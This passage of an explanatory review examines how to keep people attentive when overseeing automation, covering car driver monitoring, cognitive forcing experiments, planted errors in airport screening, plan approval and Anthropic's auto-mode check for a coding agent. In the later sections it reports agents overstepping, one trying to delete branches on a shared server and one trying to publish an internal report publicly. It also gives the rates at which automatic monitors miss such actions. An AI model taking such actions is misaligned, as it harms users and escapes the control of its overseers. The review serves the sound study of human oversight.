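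The Volvo experiments also can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented. In the first experiment, which had no reminders, the car braked automatically two seconds before impact. Without that braking, the sleeping driver would presumably have crashed.

The experiments also didn't include anyone driving manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, did. When hazards developed, drivers with the automation on made their first relevant maneuver significantly later and closer to a collision than manual drivers. They weren't consistently later to first look at the hazard, which fits the Volvo results.

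Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. The second option is difficult if more than a quarter of drivers still wait for the car to act even after a clear explanation of the exact danger.

### Safeguard ratings

In January 2026, IIHS listed one of the 14 systems it had tested, Lexus's Teammate, as "acceptable" overall. GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor". The scores for individual safeguards varied much more:

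| Safeguard | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors the driver's gaze and hands | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gives timely attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Slows down, calls for help and locks the driver out | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Leaves lane changes to the driver | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't restart unsupervised after a stop | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Allows shared steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
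| Requires seat belts and crash prevention features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

A system's overall rating doesn't reliably show how well it keeps drivers attentive. BlueCruise was rated "poor" overall despite relatively strong monitoring and good reminders, probably in part because drivers could use it with automatic emergency braking switched off. Super Cruise got a better overall rating even though its monitoring was rated "poor". The ratings are also based on how a car responds when engineers act inattentive, so they don't measure how attentive its owners are.

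One part of Euro NCAP's assisted driving assessment balances how much the car can do against how well it keeps the driver engaged, and another covers what happens in an emergency, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The balance matters because drivers have more reason to stop watching when the car is more capable. Euro NCAP counts consumer information as part of driver engagement, along with driver monitoring and collaboration between driver and car, so how a company describes its system to consumers can affect its score.

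Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP scores Kia, Toyota high on assisted driving* reports that the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X earned the top grade, "Very Good", while Tesla's results disappointed Euro NCAP. Euro NCAP's newer general safety ratings also give more weight to driver monitoring. The Euro NCAP (2026) protocol for those ratings covers temporary and longer-lasting driver states and how the car should respond.

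Automakers can change driver monitoring through software updates alone, and IIHS expected quick improvements. But the Tesla ratings in IIHS's January 2026 list were for software that predated the December 2023 recall, so they can't show whether the recall improved Tesla's monitoring. Even a better rating wouldn't show that drivers became more attentive. The Volvo study of everyday driving spanned two software updates, but its groups differed in too many other ways to show what the updates did.

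### Annoyance and evasion

Strict monitoring can backfire if it irritates drivers so much that they switch off the automation or trick the monitor. Drivers who go back to steering by hand may be no less safe, since there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. But drivers who keep the automation on and trick the monitor with a weight on the wheel lose the protection of the alerts.

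Few owners in IIHS's earlier survey found ordinary reminders annoying, though lockouts were less popular. In IIHS's 2022 survey of consumers, the people most comfortable with monitoring tended to say it would make them feel safer. People who preferred hands-free lane-centering were the most accepting of monitoring, which suggests that carmakers could offer the feature with strict monitoring without losing many customers. But most of these consumers were judging features they might buy rather than ones they used.

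Evidence that drivers evade attention monitoring is stronger than evidence that they stop using the automation. Few owners admitted to evasion when surveyed, but some Tesla users fooled the steering-wheel sensor with weights, and others learned how long they could ignore its alerts. Fewer false alerts would remove one reason for evasion. A camera is also harder to fool than a wheel sensor if covering the lens triggers an alert.

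### Which designs have evidence behind them

Reminders based on where drivers look have the best evidence for improving attention, although the main experiment also changed the instructions. There is much less evidence that any of these designs improves responses to hazards.

| Design | Effect on attention | Effect on responses to hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to watch the road | Fewer long looks away | Unknown, because the drivers without reminders had automatic braking |
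| Reminders to hold the wheel | Kept hands on the wheel | No clear benefit with obstacles; some evidence of benefit when the car drifts |
| Slowdown and lockout | Unclear; tests mostly check whether the car does it | Could stop a car with an unresponsive driver |
| Adding up short glances | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| Shared steering | Owners say they would keep their hands readier | Not tested in the owner survey |
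| Limits on speed and roads | No measured benefit | More time to respond at lower speeds |
| Training about limits | No clear benefit separate from reminders | No clear reduction in crashes with obstacles |

Surveys of whether people want cameras, wheel sensors or hands-free driving can help a carmaker choose a safeguard that customers will tolerate, but they cannot show whether that safeguard will make drivers brake in time.

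## Tests of designs that make people check AI output

Unlike a car, software that gives advice can withhold its answer until the person has thought about the case. It can also show the estimated certainty of its answer, ask for fewer approvals, or include a deliberate error to test whether anyone notices.

A useful design has to do more than make people disagree with the AI. If a warning made radiologists reject an extra fifth of the AI's suggestions at random, they would accept fewer wrong suggestions but also lose the same share of right ones.

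### Thinking before seeing the answer

Before AI, doctors used cognitive forcing, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs," to make themselves stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the pictures it failed to recognize the ingredient that needed replacing.

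The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
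|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the pictures the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

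Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, so people must have benefited less from good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would produce more right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

The experiment also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse on the pictures it got wrong. Few experiments have measured both how much people like a system and how often they miss its errors, but this one doesn't show that liking the system caused the misses, because people who don't notice an AI's mistakes have less reason to dislike it. The average difference in appeal was also small. When asked whether they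 would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, and the difference was not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, but this result depends on the measure. When participants had to find both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, only those people improved significantly on the pictures the AI got wrong. When participants only had to find the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

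Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment (n = 373) in which people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse.

Forming an opinion first also did little to stop six breast radiologists in Milan from following an AI's wrong ratings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI's rating first, and wrongly changed their answer to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it after reading the scan themselves. Committing to an answer first gives people something to compare with the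 AI's, but they may still assume that the AI knows better.

### Reminders, highlights and missing answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o, a language model. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, so even the comparison group had a mild form of cognitive forcing.

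One group of participants saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in pink and red. A fourth group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time.

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer. A good decision is following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The last two columns show how many good decisions people would make in 100 disagreements if they behaved the same way with a more accurate AI or a less accurate one.

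| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions if the AI is right in 50 | Good decisions if the AI is right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly increased the share of wrong advice people rejected. They may also have made people reject more correct advice, although those differences were not significant. If those differences are real, both designs would help with a poor AI but do harm with a good one.

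The one-sentence reminder was the only design that significantly improved the balance between using right advice and following wrong advice (*p* = 0.04). This result is surprising, and there are reasons to doubt it. The reminder did not significantly improve that balance for the bean estimates, and no design significantly raised the share of correct final answers on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that is always there, and their participants saw it only four times.

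Spending longer on the advice did not reliably lead to better decisions. People took much longer when the answer was missing, especially in the bean task, where they had to finish the calculation themselves. They rejected more bad estimates, but they also ignored more good ones, perhaps because using the advice was too much work. All three designs made the advice seem less helpful.

Highlighting may have failed partly because the colors showed how likely the model had been to produce each word, not how likely the answer was to be true. A model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities and still be right about the jar, or give every word a high probability and be wrong by 300 beans. The participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the words to highlight.

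A language model can also express doubt in a sentence, for example by writing "I'm not sure, but." *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person like this. They might have relied less on the right answers too, so this result alone doesn't show better judgment. The paper also cites a more encouraging result, that questions written to make people reason about an answer helped them recognize flawed claims.

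### Explanations that make mistakes visible

An explanation that shows where the AI went wrong should help people catch the error, but they may take the explanation as a sign of competence and not read it closely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that whether explanations help depends largely on how easy they are to check.

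Stating the AI's confidence may not be enough either. One group in the meal experiment saw the usual explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure of its suggestion, its confidence as a percentage. That group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

The radiologists in Milan followed altered ratings about half as often when they had heatmaps, which color the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI. The share they followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's rating first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. The least experienced radiologists improved the most. There is some evidence that the radiologists had not simply become more suspicious. On scans with unaltered ratings, their accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone.

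A heatmap is quick to check, which may explain why it helped more than a long written explanation would. A radiologist who sees that the AI based a high rating on a patch of normal tissue can dismiss the rating in seconds.

However, every radiologist read the same 200 scans three times, always with the heatmaps last. The readings were at least a month apart, but some of the improvement could have come from practice. The false ratings may also have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers had altered the AI's ratings, so if the heatmaps still reflected its original analysis, they could have contradicted the false ratings. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap may instead highlight the misleading feature that caused it.

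### Planting errors in real work

Airport security has the longest experience with planted errors. Screeners look at X-rays of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also looked at fewer objects before deciding that an image had no target.

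Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it is used to make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measure how many threats each screener finds. At many airports, screeners who find too few must take extra training and pass a test before they can return to work.

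In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, students searched displays of 12 shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 displays for every 250 ordinary ones. Every added display contained a T, which the researchers pointed out after the student answered. The added displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%.

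The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The planted targets improved detection rather than only making people more suspicious. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

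Making people slow down is a weaker remedy. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which the problem of missing rare targets persisted even when people had to wait before answering or were shown which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

However, when students searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the two letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because planted targets drew people's eyes toward similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. A company that plants only security flaws in code might therefore make its programmers better at finding security flaws but not at noticing other errors, such as a billing program that ignores refunds.

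Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 airport images, and about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the inserted threats, but this figure may overstate how well they would do against a terrorist who had carefully hidden a bomb. Screeners could also become good at spotting inserted pictures instead of threats.

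An employer has to use the results as well as collect them. *Airport Passenger Screening* described the US Transportation Security Administration's plans to activate threat images fully, but the administration was not yet using them. Years later, GAO, the US government's audit agency, found that some airports were not sending complete results to the national database, which limited how the results could be used for training. The administration issued new procedures in 2016.

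Software companies could adopt the same practice, but reviewing would take longer. If 1 in 200 of an agent's outputs has a serious fault, a company would have to add about 47 faulty outputs to every 1,000 real ones to raise the fault rate to 5%. At three minutes per check, that is more than two hours of extra reviewing. The company would also have to make sure no planted fault reached customers. Anthropic avoided that danger in its experiment on permission prompts because the planted commands never ran.

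Planting errors regularly may work better than testing people occasionally. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to help programmers only on the next task, although that result is uncertain. No direct evidence yet shows that planted errors make people catch more of an AI's real mistakes at work. Even for airports, Becker and colleagues describe better detection of real threats as only a possible benefit.

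### Approving a plan instead of every step

A programmer who approves one plan instead of 50 commands has more time to think about the plan, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject single commands.

A plan can still fail to show what makes a job dangerous. Anthropic describes a user who asked its agent to "clean up old branches," meaning old versions of the code. The agent found branches on a shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that listed "delete old branches" as a step would have looked fine. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which is risky if the plan is vague or the agent departs from it.

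Reviewers can also miss mistakes in the plan itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

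People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most (*p* = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who were given no questions. According to the paper's summary, looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance," which is true only in comparison with the what-if questions.

In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who were given no questions. But the same analysis also shows people doing better on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. The researchers may have accidentally reversed the coding of right and wrong judgments, in which case the questions about assumptions would have helped.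 Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but those who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts. A company that chose between the two designs by asking its users would probably choose the one that is worse at helping people catch faulty drafts.

Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of reviewing a plan but did not compare plan review with approving each step, so their experiment can't show whether people catch more errors when they make fewer, larger decisions. Plan approval clearly saves time, but there is still little evidence about its effect on safety.

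### Letting software handle routine approvals

Suppose a coding agent needs 200 approvals a day. A programmer who reads each request for 20 seconds spends 67 minutes on them. If software handled the routine requests and the programmer spent four minutes on each of the five doubtful ones, the work would take 20 minutes. That would save 47 minutes and still give each doubtful request 12 times as much of the programmer's time.

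Anthropic made a change of this kind when it switched most Claude Code plans to auto mode. When the automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website, but the automatic check stopped it.

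The main argument for the change is that, in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Its blocking rate also stayed the same throughout a session.

Filtering could also help the people who review the blocked actions. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases of an agent overstepping. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous at those rates. Someone who reviews only blocked actions would then see dangerous ones far more often than someone who reads every request. That should make it easier to stay alert, for the same reason that planted targets help people find rare ones.

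The argument against the change is that people can't catch what they don't see, and at the earlier test's rates, 17% of dangerous actions would go ahead unseen. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully. It was better suited to people who had no check at all or who clicked through prompts without reading them.

People may also be less prepared when the software does ask. A programmer who has been in a meeting for an hour has to work out what the agent was doing before judging whether its next step is safe. If the final decision is left to that programmer, the share of dangerous actions they stop is:

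share the software refers × share the person recognizes

If the software refers 83% of dangerous actions to the programmer, who recognizes 90% of those, about 75% are stopped. If the programmer has lost track of the job and recognizes only 40%, about 33% are stopped. That is still much better than the paid testers did, but most of the dangerous actions go through. Claude Code partly avoids this problem by blocking the action first, so a distracted user has to do something before it can go ahead.

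Gan and Gan warn that reviewers' skill could also fade over the years. They model two possible remedies. An organization could pay for enough practice to keep its reviewers able to catch at least half of errors whenever the automatic checker fails. With the best checker, this added about 15% to the organization's costs. Reviewers could also reject more work while the checker is down. Letting them wrongly reject 20% of sound work instead of 5% raised the share of errors they caught at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. The organization is hypothetical, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off and don't predict what a real company would pay.

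Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, also seems to favor the automatic check. But a difference in flagging could produce that gap by itself. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
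| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The two modes would be equally dangerous, but auto mode would look more than twice as safe. If the safety systems instead flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the comparison would understate its advantage. To settle the question, Anthropic could publish the share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful, ideally after assigning users to the modes at random.

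### Testing whether reviewers understand the work

Automatic checks and plan approval both leave someone responsible for work they may not have read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It also cites randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and did not work much faster on average.

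Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test whether their staff understand what they are building. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, in a meeting similar to a thesis defense. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but would not have to explain things about AI models that nobody in the industry understands. No one person would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team understood each important part.

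If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it could show that it understood the work. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. Auditors would examine only a sample of the work, so the cost could be modest, but everyone would still have a reason to prepare.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these audits make people catch more errors. The closest evidence Bodkin and colleagues cite is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that expecting an audit could change behavior, but a company could also make people accountable more cheaply, for example by recording who approved each change.

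A trial could randomly assign audits to some teams and plant the same kinds of errors in every team's work. It would have to count the errors people missed as well as the grades they received, because a programmer could explain a billing program clearly and still not notice that it omits refunds.
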